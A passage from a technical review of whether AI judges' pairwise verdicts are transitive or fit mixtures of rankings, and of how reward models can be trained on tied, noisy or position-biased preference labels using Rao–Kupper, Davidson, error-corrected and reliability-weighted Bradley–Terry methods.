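A paper that rejects "random utility" may therefore have rejected either strong transitivity or the mixture condition, which are very different findings. Chawla and colleagues list Thurstone's model among those that imply strong transitivity. That is true of Thurstone's Case V, where all the spreads are equal, but not of his general law. Suppose a judge's impressions of answers A, B and C average 1, 0.5 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.2 and 3. A beats B 96% of the time and B beats C 57% of the time, but A beats C only 63% of the time. Strong transitivity fails, although the answers have a single order and the judge's only fault is that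 its impressions of C vary so much.

### Llama models choosing between gambles

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested whether the choices of ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models satisfied weak transitivity and the mixture condition. The models chose between gambles from five sets of five gambles each, and three of the sets came from Tversky's original experiment. In one set, the gambles ranged in small steps from a 7/24 chance of winning 5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning 4.00.

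Each model chose from every pair in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, which gave 20 choices per pair in each format and 60,000 choices in total. The formats differed only in how the prompt wrote the prizes and whether it gave chances as fractions or percentages.

Song and colleagues compared each condition with an unconstrained model that allowed any choice probabilities. They used the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the probabilities that the two models assigned to the data before being fitted to it. They counted a value above 3.16 as substantial evidence for the condition and a value below 0.316 as a violation. Of 600 Bayes factors, only 11 showed a violation, ten of the mixture condition and one of weak transitivity.

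All 11 came from models tuned for chat or for following instructions, and Llama 3 8B Instruct produced seven of them. Six occurred in the one format that combined percentages with a dollar sign. For most models, the mixture condition also had the highest Bayes factor in most cases.

That success is less impressive than it looks, because Song and colleagues pooled the two presentation orders. A model that always chose the first gamble would split every pair 10–10, which satisfies both conditions. For five options, only 5% of all possible sets of choice probabilities satisfy the mixture condition, so its Bayes factor can't exceed about 20. Even splits lie in the middle of that 5% and would give a Bayes factor close to the maximum. Weak transitivity would get a Bayes factor near 1, because an even split is on the border between one majority order and another.

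The untuned models' choices fit the mixture condition most consistently. These models may have been drawing from several rankings of the gambles, but guessing or choosing by position would have given the same result.

### One ranking or several on four tasks

Chawla and colleagues ran a larger study with seven open-weight models and four tasks of 50 items each. The models picked the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit. They compared all 1,225 pairs in each task under four wordings and in both orders, and repeated each comparison several times. The items were labeled with randomly chosen letters.

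The researchers ordered the items by average win rate and measured how far each triple fell short of strong transitivity. For a triple in which A ranks above B and B above C,

shortfall = the larger of P(AB) and P(BC), minus P(AC), or zero if that is negative.

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. Strong transitivity requires A to beat C at least 80% of the time, so if A beats C only 70% of the time, the shortfall is 10 percentage points. Sampling error produces some shortfall even if strong transitivity holds. To estimate how much, Chawla and colleagues fitted a curve in which the choice probability could only rise with the gap in average win rate, and simulated 1,000 datasets from it.

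The observed shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one in nearly every combination of model and task. This was still true when the test was repeated within a single wording and order, so pooling across wordings and orders was not the cause. The size of the excess varied widely. Within a fixed wording and order, it was typically 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

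The test supports only the conclusion that no single set of scores with the same noise on every item can explain the choices. Chawla and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that no single ranking can explain them. But a judge with one ranking would also fail the test if it found some pairs harder to compare than others. The prisoners who compared rectangles failed it too, although area gives rectangles a single correct order.

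Some choices look harder to reconcile with any ranking. In the car dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

To see whether several rankings would do better, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models:

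P(AB) = sum over k of π_k × [ α_k / 2 + (1 − α_k) × logistic(λ_Ak − λ_Bk) ].

Here π_k is the probability of using component k, λ_Ak is A's score in that component, and α_k is the probability that the choice is made by a fair coin toss instead of by the scores. The researchers included the coin toss because the models' responses often described the choice as random. They summarised the weights π_k as an effective number of components, which is 1 if a single component has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally.

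The effective number was 1.6 or more in 19 of the 28 combinations, and close to 1 in the other nine. To check for overfitting, the researchers hid all the verdicts on a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture usually predicted the hidden verdicts at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model. Its gains were largest on half-lives and the car dilemmas, and small or absent on jokes and cities, even though most of the models had several components on those tasks too. An effective number above 1 is therefore not good evidence of several rankings unless the mixture also improves prediction.

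The fit leaves some failures unexplained. In eight combinations it produced a single component, with an effective number of 1.00, yet strong transitivity failed significantly in all eight. OLMo 3 7B on half-lives had one of the largest excess shortfalls in the study, 7.7 points. A single Bradley–Terry component satisfies strong transitivity, with or without coin tosses, so something else must have caused these failures, possibly noise that differs between pairs or a fixed cyclic rule.

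At the other extreme, DeepSeek-R1 14B on the car dilemmas and OLMo on cities had effective numbers near 4.9, out of a maximum of five. In tests on simulated data, the method was less reliable with five components, especially when they were similar.

A model can produce several rankings without having several sets of values. Cities have a correct order by population, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third of 50 in two mixture components and 41st in the dominant one. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion". In this report, it counts as a form of incapacity that looks like a mixture of rankings.

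### Moral choices tested one order at a time

Wasson and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which of two wrongs was morally worse. Each wrong was a one-sentence scene in which someone violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or physical care. The researchers used six groups of scenes of varying severity and presented every pair in both orders. This gave 12 choice sets per model and 60 in all, each with 21 choice probabilities.

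They switched reasoning off and read the probabilities from the first token of the reply, so there was no sampling error and they could check the conditions exactly. For the mixture test, they listed all 5,040 rankings of seven principles and calculated whether any weighting of those rankings reproduced the 21 probabilities.

| Requirement | Choice sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One order, followed at least half the time on every pair | 36 of 60 (60%) |
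| One order, followed at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 of 60 (13%) |
| Some mixture of rankings | 13 of 60 (22%) |

Wasson and colleagues call the structure partial and unstable, but 60% is far more than chance would produce. With seven principles there are 2,097,152 possible patterns of majority choices, and only 5,040 of them fit a single ranking. If each majority choice were equally likely to go either way, about one set in 400 would fit one.

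Position may account for some of this success. Changing the order of presentation altered the ranking, or the violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one group of scenes, it reversed Gemini's ranking except for the order of two neighbouring principles. A preference for one position could cause this. If the prompts arranged each pair according to one fixed list of principles, a model that always picked the first scene would reproduce that list as its ranking. After the swap, it would produce the list in reverse, and it would pass all three tests both times.

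Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 choice sets, as many evaluations do. For four of the five models, the averaged choices fitted both a single order and a mixture of rankings. None of Gemini's 12 sets had passed the mixture test, but their average did. Wasson and colleagues say that the averaged rankings match none of the individual ones. Their results support this for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is the same as its ranking in both orders of the fourth group.

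An average of mixtures is itself a mixture, so if every set passes the mixture test, their average passes too. The average of sets that fail can also pass, because averaging pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle.

Averaging sets of choices can create or remove violations of weak transitivity. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which P(AB), the probability of choosing A over B, is 90% in one set and 20% in another. P(BC) and P(AC) are 60% and 90% in the first set, and 90% and 0% in the second. The majority choices within each set form a consistent ranking, but the averages for P(AB), P(BC) and P(AC) are 55%, 75% and 45%, which form a cycle.

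### Near ties and near certainties

A judge that is practically indifferent can still fail weak transitivity. If it picks A over B 50.1% of the time, B over C 50.1% and A over C 49.9%, its majority verdicts form a cycle. Wasson and colleagues had no margin for near ties, so some of the 24 sets that failed the weak test may have failed for this reason. A fairer test would look for cycles only among pairs where the judge picks one answer clearly more than half the time, for example more than 55%.

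The mixture condition does not have this problem. When all the probabilities are near one half, P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) is also near one half, far below the limit of 1. The condition can fail for three answers only if at least one choice probability exceeds two thirds.

The mixture condition is instead easy to violate when a judge's choices are nearly certain. If a judge picks A over B and B over C 99.9% of the time each, it can pick C over A at most 0.2% of the time without violating the condition. If it does so 1% of the time, no mixture of rankings reproduces its choices exactly, but one comes within 0.3 percentage points on every pair, so a developer would still consider the judge orderly. In practice, at least three of the eight sets that followed one order 90% of the time still failed the mixture test.

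The paper reports only whether each set passed, so the 22% figure doesn't show how badly the other sets failed. It also leaves the value of its numerical tolerance blank. But Wasson and colleagues have published all 60 sets of probabilities, so other researchers could measure how far each one is from the nearest mixture.

Sampling error makes near ties more of a problem when researchers estimate probabilities from few verdicts. Regenwetter and colleagues warn that tests of weak transitivity can report violations far too often in small samples if the true probabilities are near one half. Ordinary significance tests also go wrong when the best estimate lies on the boundary of what a model allows. Regenwetter and colleagues cite Iverson and Falmagne's 1985 reanalysis of Tversky's experiment, which used a corrected test and found that only one of Tversky's violations remained significant.

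Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used response times to separate noise from real cycles, since people decide faster when their preference is stronger. In two datasets of human choices between lotteries, they concluded that 19% and 14% of the cycles they could test reflected truly cyclic preferences. The length of an AI judge's reasoning might serve the same purpose, but researchers would first have to show that judges reason longer about closer pairs.

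### Why two studies disagree about mixtures

Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings often predicts choices better than a single ranking, while Wasson and colleagues found that most choice sets fit no mixture. Both findings can be right because the two teams applied different standards to different kinds of data.

Chawla and colleagues looked for the best-fitting mixture of rankings and compared its predictions with those of a single ranking. They did not test whether the choices satisfied the mixture condition. Every model they fitted satisfies it automatically, even with the coin tosses, because tossing a fair coin for each pair gives the same probabilities as drawing a ranking at random when all rankings are equally likely. A mixture can therefore predict choices well even when those choices fail an exact test, as in the example with 99.9% and 1%.

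The coin tosses also help the fit on noisy data because they keep the predicted probabilities away from 0% and 100%. An occasional odd verdict then counts less against an otherwise good ranking.

The two studies also obtained the choices differently. Chawla and colleagues sampled complete replies, and the reasoning models among the seven reasoned before they chose. Such a model can settle on a criterion by chance and then follow it, as is assumed in a mixture of rankings. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities before any reasoning, so the model had made no random choice that could have selected a ranking. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 2.5 14B is not a reasoning model and had several components on all four tasks.

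How the studies pooled their verdicts may matter more. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to verdicts pooled over four wordings and both orders, while Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately. When Wasson and colleagues averaged their sets, four of the five models passed the mixture test, so both studies favour mixtures on pooled data. Some of the components Chawla and colleagues found could be rankings tied to a particular wording or order rather than rankings the model drew at random.

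The studies also used different tasks and models. Two of Chawla and colleagues' tasks have correct answers, and none of their seven models was among Wasson and colleagues' five. Running both analyses on the same verdicts would be more informative than another study of either kind. Researchers could do this with Chawla and colleagues' data by testing the mixture condition on triples within one wording and order, allowing for sampling error.

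### When pairwise verdicts cannot identify a mixture

Failing the mixture condition rules out every mixture of rankings, but passing it doesn't show that a judge uses more than one ranking. Even if the judge does, its pairwise verdicts may not reveal which ones. Suppose a judge picks each of three answers half the time against each of the others. It might follow the ranking A, B, C in half its calls and C, B, A in the other half. It might instead alternate between B, C, A and A, C, B, or toss a coin every time. More calls would not distinguish these possibilities, because all three produce the same choice probabilities.

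The ambiguity grows quickly with the number of answers. Five answers have 120 possible rankings but only ten pairs, so ten measured probabilities would have to determine 119 independent weights.

Assumptions about the rankings can make the problem solvable. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that pairwise probabilities determine a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models, except in a negligible set of special cases. The proof requires at least five items and data on every pair, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026).

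Four items are too few because two sets of scores, plus the weight between them, have seven unknowns, and four items form only six pairs. With five items, there are nine unknowns and ten pairs. The proof doesn't cover the five components and coin tosses in Chawla and colleagues' model, so their tests on simulated data matter.

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in their survey of preference learning, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, cite a result that without such assumptions, pairwise choices can't identify the different kinds of preference in a mixed group of annotators, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that forced choice also hides ties, which adds to the ambiguity.

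*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that standard estimation methods can't use anonymous verdicts to recover how much preferences vary between annotators, but that pairs of verdicts from the same annotator are enough. For an AI judge, a single call corresponds to an annotator. To help distinguish a judge that draws one criterion per call from one that tosses a coin for each verdict, a developer could ask for verdicts on two pairs of answers in one call, with a more accurate answer and a shorter one in each pair. The first judge would pick the accurate answer both times or the short answer both times, while the second would pick one of each in about half its calls.

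This test assumes that the judge doesn't repeat its first choice just to stay consistent. Varying the order of the answers would at least show whether the judge was choosing the same position each time.

Asking for a full ranking of three answers in each call would reveal even more. The judge that alternates between A, B, C and C, B, A would return only those two, while a judge with no preference would return all six possible rankings. But a ranking can't contain a cycle, so this method would make a judge with a fixed cyclic rule look consistent. A developer who suspects such a rule still needs separate verdicts on each pair.

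## Training a reward model when instability means ties or errors

Before training, a developer must label every pair, including those on which the judge is unstable. If the answers are nearly equal, or the judge misses a real difference, one score per answer can still describe their quality, so it makes sense to fit a reward model. But the two cases need different labels, because the model should give tied answers similar scores and still separate answers whose difference the judge missed.

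### Coin-toss labels on tied pairs

Let Δ be the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. Training changes Δ according to the slope of the loss, which is logistic(Δ) − 1 if the label favours A and logistic(Δ) if it favours B. When the answers are equal and a coin toss decides the label, the average slope is

½ × (logistic(Δ) − 1) + ½ × logistic(Δ) = logistic(Δ) − ½.

A label of one half, which counts the pair as half a win for each answer, gives the loss the same slope as random labels do on average. Random labels on tied pairs therefore push the gap towards zero on average, so they add variance but not bias. Once the gap is zero, a label of one half leaves it there, but each random label pushes it away again.

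This averaging needs many labels, and most pairs get only one. With a single hard label, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the reward gap grows, so a large network can learn a strong preference from a label that was random. *ResponseRank* (2025) compares this to a classifier that fits its training labels perfectly and gives extreme, overconfident probabilities. Even with ten labels, a tied pair splits 7–3 or more unevenly 34% of the time, and a 7–3 split implies a gap of 0.85. The network tends to score similar answers alike, however, so labels on other pairs can cancel some of these false gaps.

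A developer could also leave the ties out. *RENEW* (2026), which trains models to predict what happens in simple game environments, compared excluding ties with labelling them one half. The differences were small and inconsistent. In the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, including ties reduced the baseline method's error from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised the error of the paper's own method from 0.078 to 0.085. The margins of error overlapped in both cases.

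### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

If the judge can declare a tie, the choice model needs a third outcome. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe two extensions of Bradley–Terry, one by Rao and Kupper from 1967 and one by Davidson from 1970. In the Rao–Kupper model,

P(A wins) = logistic(Δ − α) and P(B wins) = logistic(−Δ − α),

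and the remaining probability goes to a tie. In the Davidson model,

P(A wins) = e^(Δ/2) / D, P(B wins) = e^(−Δ/2) / D and P(tie) = 2ν / D,

where D = e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2) + 2ν. The constants α and ν control how readily the judge declares a tie, and both models reduce to Bradley–Terry when these are zero. Chen and colleagues chose α = log 3 and ν = 1, so that equal answers tie half the time. With those values, the models give the following probabilities.

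| Gap Δ | Rao–Kupper: A wins / tie / B wins | Davidson: A wins / tie / B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 1 | 47.5% / 41.5% / 10.9% | 38.7% / 47.0% / 14.3% |
| 3 | 87.0% / 11.4% / 1.6% | 66.8% / 29.8% / 3.3% |

Rao and Kupper treated a tie as a judge's inability to perceive a small difference, with α as the threshold that a difference must exceed. Davidson instead required that ties leave the relative odds of the two answers unchanged, so A's wins outnumber B's by a factor of e^Δ, as in Bradley–Terry. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes Davidson's model as having a gate that determines whether there is a winner and a separate Bradley–Terry step that determines which answer wins. The Rao–Kupper model can't be split in this way.

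A developer who discards ties and fits plain Bradley–Terry to the remaining verdicts will recover the right gap under Davidson's model but exaggerate it under Rao–Kupper. In the table's second row, A's wins outnumber B's by 4.35 to 1, which implies a gap of 1.47 instead of the true gap of 1.

Forcing the judge to break its ties at random has the opposite effect. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, work out the result under Rao–Kupper. With θ = e^α, the fitted gap is

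Δ + log( (2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−Δ)) ).

The second term always has the opposite sign to Δ, so it shrinks the gap, by at most log((1 + θ²) / 2θ). With θ = 3, a gap of 1 becomes 0.77. Under Davidson's model with ν = 1, breaking ties at random exactly halves every gap.

This is compatible with the earlier result that random labels don't bias a true tie, because a gap of zero stays at zero under both models. The shrinkage comes from pairs with a real gap that the judge sometimes calls equal.

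### Results of training on ties

Both 2024 papers tested their methods with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO gives each answer an implicit score of β × log(its probability under the model being trained / its probability under the starting model), where β is a constant, and uses these scores in the usual reward-model loss.

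Chen and colleagues generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two closest in score formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the translations worse. Versions of DPO based on Rao–Kupper or Davidson, trained on both kinds of pairs, produced translations about as good as those from ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, and they drifted less from the starting model. Less drift is a smaller gain than better translations, but it is useful because a model that moves far from its starting point may lose other abilities.

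The score gaps changed more. On new tied pairs, a model trained only on clear pairs had score gaps with a standard deviation of 13.2, and its implied preferences were mostly close to 0% or 100%. With the Rao–Kupper version, the standard deviation was 1.3. The first model was trained on no tied pairs, so its false gaps can't have come from memorising their labels. Discarding ties can therefore leave a model that scores tied responses far apart because it never learned to treat them as equal.

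Liu and colleagues had two language models mark tied pairs among more than 160,000 human preferences. Llama 3 70B found 847 and Qwen2 72B found 3,553, so the number of ties depended heavily on the judge. A tie-aware version of DPO beat ordinary DPO more often as the share of tied pairs in training rose, though less clearly with Qwen's ties than with Llama's. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen marked too many pairs as tied. They also tried undoing the shrinkage on data with no marked ties. With θ = 5, a small model's accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 53.3% to 60.4%, and a larger model beat ordinary DPO in 54% to 56% of the comparisons that had a winner.

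*Reward Lightning* (2026) also trains its reward model, for video generation, with a tie-aware loss, because plain Bradley–Terry often gave tied videos substantially different scores. All these methods assume that a declared tie is a real one.

### Random errors shrink the gaps

Suppose instead that A is better and that an error-free judge would pick it with probability p. The actual judge reports the opposite verdict with probability e, whichever answer is better. It then picks A with probability

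(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e.

If p is 0.9 and e is 0.2, the observed rate is 0.74. The score gap inferred from it is log(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05, less than half the true gap of log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20. The better answer still scores higher as long as e is below one half, the point at which the verdicts contain no information.

Large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones. With e at 0.2, a rate of 0.6 becomes 0.56, which cuts the gap from 0.41 to 0.24, while a rate of 0.99 becomes 0.794, which cuts it from 4.60 to 1.35. No observed rate can exceed 1 − e, so no observed gap can exceed 1.39. This uneven shrinkage also breaks the Bradley–Terry pattern, in which gaps add. If A leads B by 2.20 and B leads C by 2.20, the observed gap is 1.05 for each neighbouring pair, but the gap between A and C is 1.34 instead of 2.10. Random errors alone can therefore make verdicts look as if no single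 set of scores could explain them.

A developer who knows the error rate e can recover the true rate p as (observed rate − e) / (1 − 2e). The correction magnifies sampling error, so in the example, estimating p as precisely as with an error-free judge takes about six times as many verdicts. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also suggests that random noise mainly increases the amount of data needed. When Bradley–Terry noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, the paper's scaling trend persisted with a slightly looser fit, and its authors think the noise would average out with more comparisons. Bradley–Terry noise falls mostly on close pairs, so it is milder than the same error rate spread evenly across all pairs.

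In practice e is an estimate. *DrEM* (2026), a paper on video recommendation, proves that a corrected loss equals the error-free loss on average if the estimated error rate is exact, and that the benefit shrinks as the estimate gets worse. Overestimates are especially troublesome because they can produce impossible rates. If e is really 0.1 but the developer assumes 0.2, a true rate of 0.9 becomes 0.82 in the data and 1.03 after correction. Training toward a rate above 1 would push the reward gap up without limit.

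The correction can also do harm when the judge made no errors. If a judge picks A 74% of the time because the answers are fairly close, the true gap is 1.05, and correcting for e = 0.2 would inflate it to 2.20. For an exact tie, the correction leaves the rate at 0.5 on average for any e, but makes the estimate noisier.

Another option doesn't require knowing e. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies losses whose values for a verdict of A and a verdict of B always sum to the same constant. Random errors then multiply the average loss by 1 − 2e and add a constant, so the best reward function stays the best for any e below one half. The usual logistic loss lacks this property. However, a symmetric loss discards the size of the preference. If the loss for a verdict is one minus the probability the model assigned to it, a flexible model does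 best by making the reward gap between A and B as large as possible, even when A wins only 51% of the time. Such a loss would be a poor choice for data full of near-ties.

### Errors that follow position

The derivation assumed that errors are independent of everything else, which is not true of a judge that always picks the first answer. Calling this judge repeatedly with the answers in the same order makes its wrong labels look certain, and calling it equally often in both orders makes answers of different quality look tied.

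The figures below compare what a reward model would learn from three kinds of invented pairs. Pairs of the first kind are true ties. The other two kinds have a true gap of 2.20, but in one the judge has a random error rate of 0.2, and in the other it always picks the first answer.

| Labelling method | True tie (gap 0) | Random errors (gap 2.20) | First-slot judge (gap 2.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of many calls in one order | 0 | 1.05 | No limit, in favour of the first answer |
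| Share of many calls in both orders | 0 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Both orders, corrected for e = 0.2 | 0 | 2.20 | 0 |
| One call per order, dropping disagreements | 0, with half the pairs left | 2.09, with 62% left | No pairs left |

None of these methods recovers the gap from the first-slot judge, because its verdicts contain no information about quality. A tie-aware loss would make matters worse by treating the false ties as evidence that the answers are equal. Most real judges respond to both position and content, so some information about the gap can be recovered from their verdicts.

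### Repeated votes

Taking a majority vote over repeated calls helps most when the judge's errors are random. If each call has a 20% chance of error, the majority of three independent calls is wrong 10.4% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong 5.8%. On true ties, the developer pays for three or five calls and gets a label as random as one call would give. Using the share of votes as the label avoids this, because a 3–2 split then counts as weak evidence.

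But many judges rarely change their verdict on a repeated call. GPT-4o, for example, is almost perfectly repeatable on MT-Bench. Repetition can add little in such cases, as *Switchcraft* (2026) found when training a system to choose the best model for each query. The paper ran each model 20 times per query and used the share of correct answers as the training label. Most shares were close to 0 or 1, so the new labels hardly changed the training problem. Those calls might have been more useful on new pairs.

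### Soft labels from the judge's probabilities

A cheaper way to get a graded label is to read the probability q that the judge gives to A before it names a winner, and train with

loss = −q × log logistic(Δ) − (1 − q) × log logistic(−Δ).

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared a judge's single most likely verdict with the average of all its possible verdicts, weighted by probability. The average agreed with the reference labels more often in 92 of 120 cases. Part of the advantage came from resolving false ties. When GPT-4o scored answers separately, its most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, but the averages picked the right answer on 72% of those.

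Prompting the judge to reason first removes much of this information. The average standard deviation of GPT-4o's verdicts on pairs from RewardBench fell from 0.065 to 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. But smaller judges often needed the reasoning to compare two answers well, so a developer may have to choose between a more accurate verdict and a more informative probability.

*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that models' probabilities contain information that hard labels discard. Among texts with the same label, more human annotators tended to agree when the model gave that label a higher probability, at least in two of the categories. But regressions on the raw probabilities were not consistently better than regressions on hard labels until the researchers used some human labels to correct them.

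A judge can be overconfident on hard problems even if it isn't overconfident overall. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge's probabilities directly as rewards for answers to mathematics problems. On hard problems, the average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The same judge was slightly underconfident on the full training set, so a check on ordinary problems would have missed the fault. The paper recommends recalibrating with about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

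When a judge has position bias, averaging its probabilities over both orders can understate the gap between two answers. Suppose the answers themselves contribute 2.20 to the judge's log-odds of picking A, and the first slot adds 3 in favor of whichever answer is there. The judge then picks A with probability 0.99 when A comes first and 0.31 when it comes second. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.65, which corresponds to log-odds of only 0.63, while averaging the log-odds recovers 2.20 exactly. Averaging log-odds works only if the position bonus is the same in both orders and the judge's probabilities are meaningful. If the probabilities are not meaningful, this method gives extreme ones extra weight.

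Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, found that discarding the probabilities can help. For each of eight small judges, they averaged the probabilities over both presentation orders, then fitted Bradley–Terry either to those averages or to the winners alone. For single judges, using only the winners often ranked news summaries at least as close to the human ranking. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rank correlation was 0.446 with winners and 0.424 with probabilities. When they combined all eight judges, probabilities did better (0.494 against 0.473), presumably because the judges' separate distortions partly cancelled out.

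### Dropping or reversing doubtful labels

Many developers drop unstable pairs. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), for example, had a judge compare 382 pairs in both orders and kept the 307 on which it gave the same verdict both times. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) is stricter and keeps only pairs that the judge gets right in both orders, which requires a reference answer.

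Dropping pairs whose verdict reverses when the answers are swapped removes those decided by position, but half of the pairs on which the judge picks at random survive, each with a hard label. Errors that are the same in both orders, such as a preference for length, all survive. Judges reverse themselves more often on close pairs, so the filter removes a larger share of these than of pairs that differ widely in quality. A reward model trained on what remains has fewer examples of the fine distinctions it may later have to make between two good answers.

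Researchers disagree about whether those close pairs are worth keeping. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided a preference dataset by the gap between language models' ratings of the two answers in each pair. DPO worked best on pairs with large gaps and worst on pairs with small ones. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) also found that pairs with small gaps made poor training data, but no choice of pairs left the model worse than before training. Training on close pairs with DPO may therefore improve a model little without doing it lasting harm.

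Pang and colleagues proposed using DPO on the clear pairs and then training the model to imitate the preferred answer in each close pair. This treats both answers as good examples, so a random label matters little. With Llama-3-8B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.4% to 14.4%. On Arena-Hard, however, the two reported win rates fell from 20.4% to 16.6% and from 31.2% to 26.3%. The method was also sensitive to the definition of a close pair. Raising the threshold from half a rating point to one point cut the AlpacaEval win rate to 6.5%, below that of ordinary DPO.

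These results don't transfer directly to reward models. Pang and colleagues attribute the poor results from close pairs partly to a fault in DPO, which can lower the probability of both answers at once. A separate reward model only assigns scores, so it has no such probabilities to lower and can't learn by imitating an answer. The case for dropping close pairs is therefore weaker for a reward model, and labels of one half or soft labels are the more natural way to keep them.

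Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets and found that dropping flagged pairs was usually better than reversing their labels, though reversing would seem better if the label is wrong. Their most successful method flagged a pair when most of six reward models disagreed with its label. To compare the methods, they trained a model with DPO on each version of the data and averaged the scores that another reward model gave its answers.

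| Dataset | No cleaning | Six models: drop | Six models: reverse | One GPT-4o judge: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.11 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.19 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 6.93 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5.66 |

Reversing the flagged labels gave worse results than no cleaning on three of the datasets. When Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2, they found many vague or empty prompts, such as a bare greeting. Neither answer to such a prompt should be preferred, so reversing the label can't help. The single judge did worse partly because it had to pick a winner between answers of similar quality, and so kept or dropped those pairs almost at random.

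Yeh and Li say that removing 20% to 30% of the data works best, but their results vary more than this suggests. With one method on UltraFeedback, every removal rate from 10% to 40% gave a lower average score than no cleaning. They also could not check which labels were wrong.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) did check. When it used two strong reward models to choose which labels to reverse, people agreed with 92% of the reversed labels. When it used a single weaker model, they agreed with only 57%, which is little better than a coin toss, so dropping those pairs would lose almost nothing. Dropping also seems to be a fairly safe default in *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), where removing pairs whose label a separate reward model disagreed with improved two models on almost all benchmarks. But when the reward model is wrong about a hard pair that was labeled correctly, dropping the pair removes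 an example that could have corrected the model.

### Estimating each judge's reliability

With several judges, a developer can estimate how reliable each one is from the verdicts alone. Qian and colleagues propose a model called BT-σ, in which judge k picks A over B with probability

logistic( (s_A − s_B) / σ_k ).

Here s_A and s_B are scores that all the judges share, and a large σ_k means judge k responds weakly to differences in quality. The model estimates the scores and the σ values together, so judges with a large σ have less influence. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but multiplies by a sensitivity γ_k instead of dividing by σ_k.

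Crowd-BT, an older model for human workers, instead gives each judge a probability of reversing its label, like the error rate e. The two kinds of judge can pick the better answer equally often on one pair but not on another. At a gap of 2.20, a judge with an error rate of 0.2 and a judge with a σ of 2.1 both pick the better answer 74% of the time. At a gap of 6, the first picks it 80% of the time and the second 95%. Xu, Tan and colleagues consider the second kind more realistic for language models, which rarely reverse labels at random but differ in how finely they distinguish answers. A developer could check which kind a particular judge resembles by testing it on pairs with a large, known gap in quality.

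In simulations by Xu, Tan and colleagues, treating all judges as equal biased the scores, and more data only narrowed the margins of error around the wrong values. On Chatbot Arena, weighting ten judges by their estimated sensitivity raised the rank correlation with the human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996. BT-σ brought smaller gains over counting all judges equally. Averaged over four criteria, it raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.494 to 0.505 on news summaries and from 0.585 to 0.598 on dialogue.

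With only one judge, σ has no effect on the ranking these methods produce, because multiplying all the scores by the same number gives the same probabilities. The estimates also reflect consistency more than accuracy. Across the eight judges on news summaries, reliability, measured as 1/σ, had a 0.90 correlation with freedom from cycles but only 0.72 with agreement with people. If most of the judges prefer long answers, the shared scores will partly measure length, and the judge that tracks length most closely may get the most weight. Qian and colleagues warn that better agreement doesn't remove biases that the judges share.

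Both teams tested rankings, not reward models. The formula would carry over easily, with the reward model's scores replacing s_A and s_B. The nearest evidence from training is *Users as Annotators* (2025), which simulated users of varying attentiveness, estimated how attentive each one was and kept the top 80%. DPO on the remaining data raised the average reward by more than 10%. But inattentive users make independent mistakes, which are the easiest for such methods to handle, while AI judges trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes on the same pairs.

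## Training a reward model when no single ranking fits

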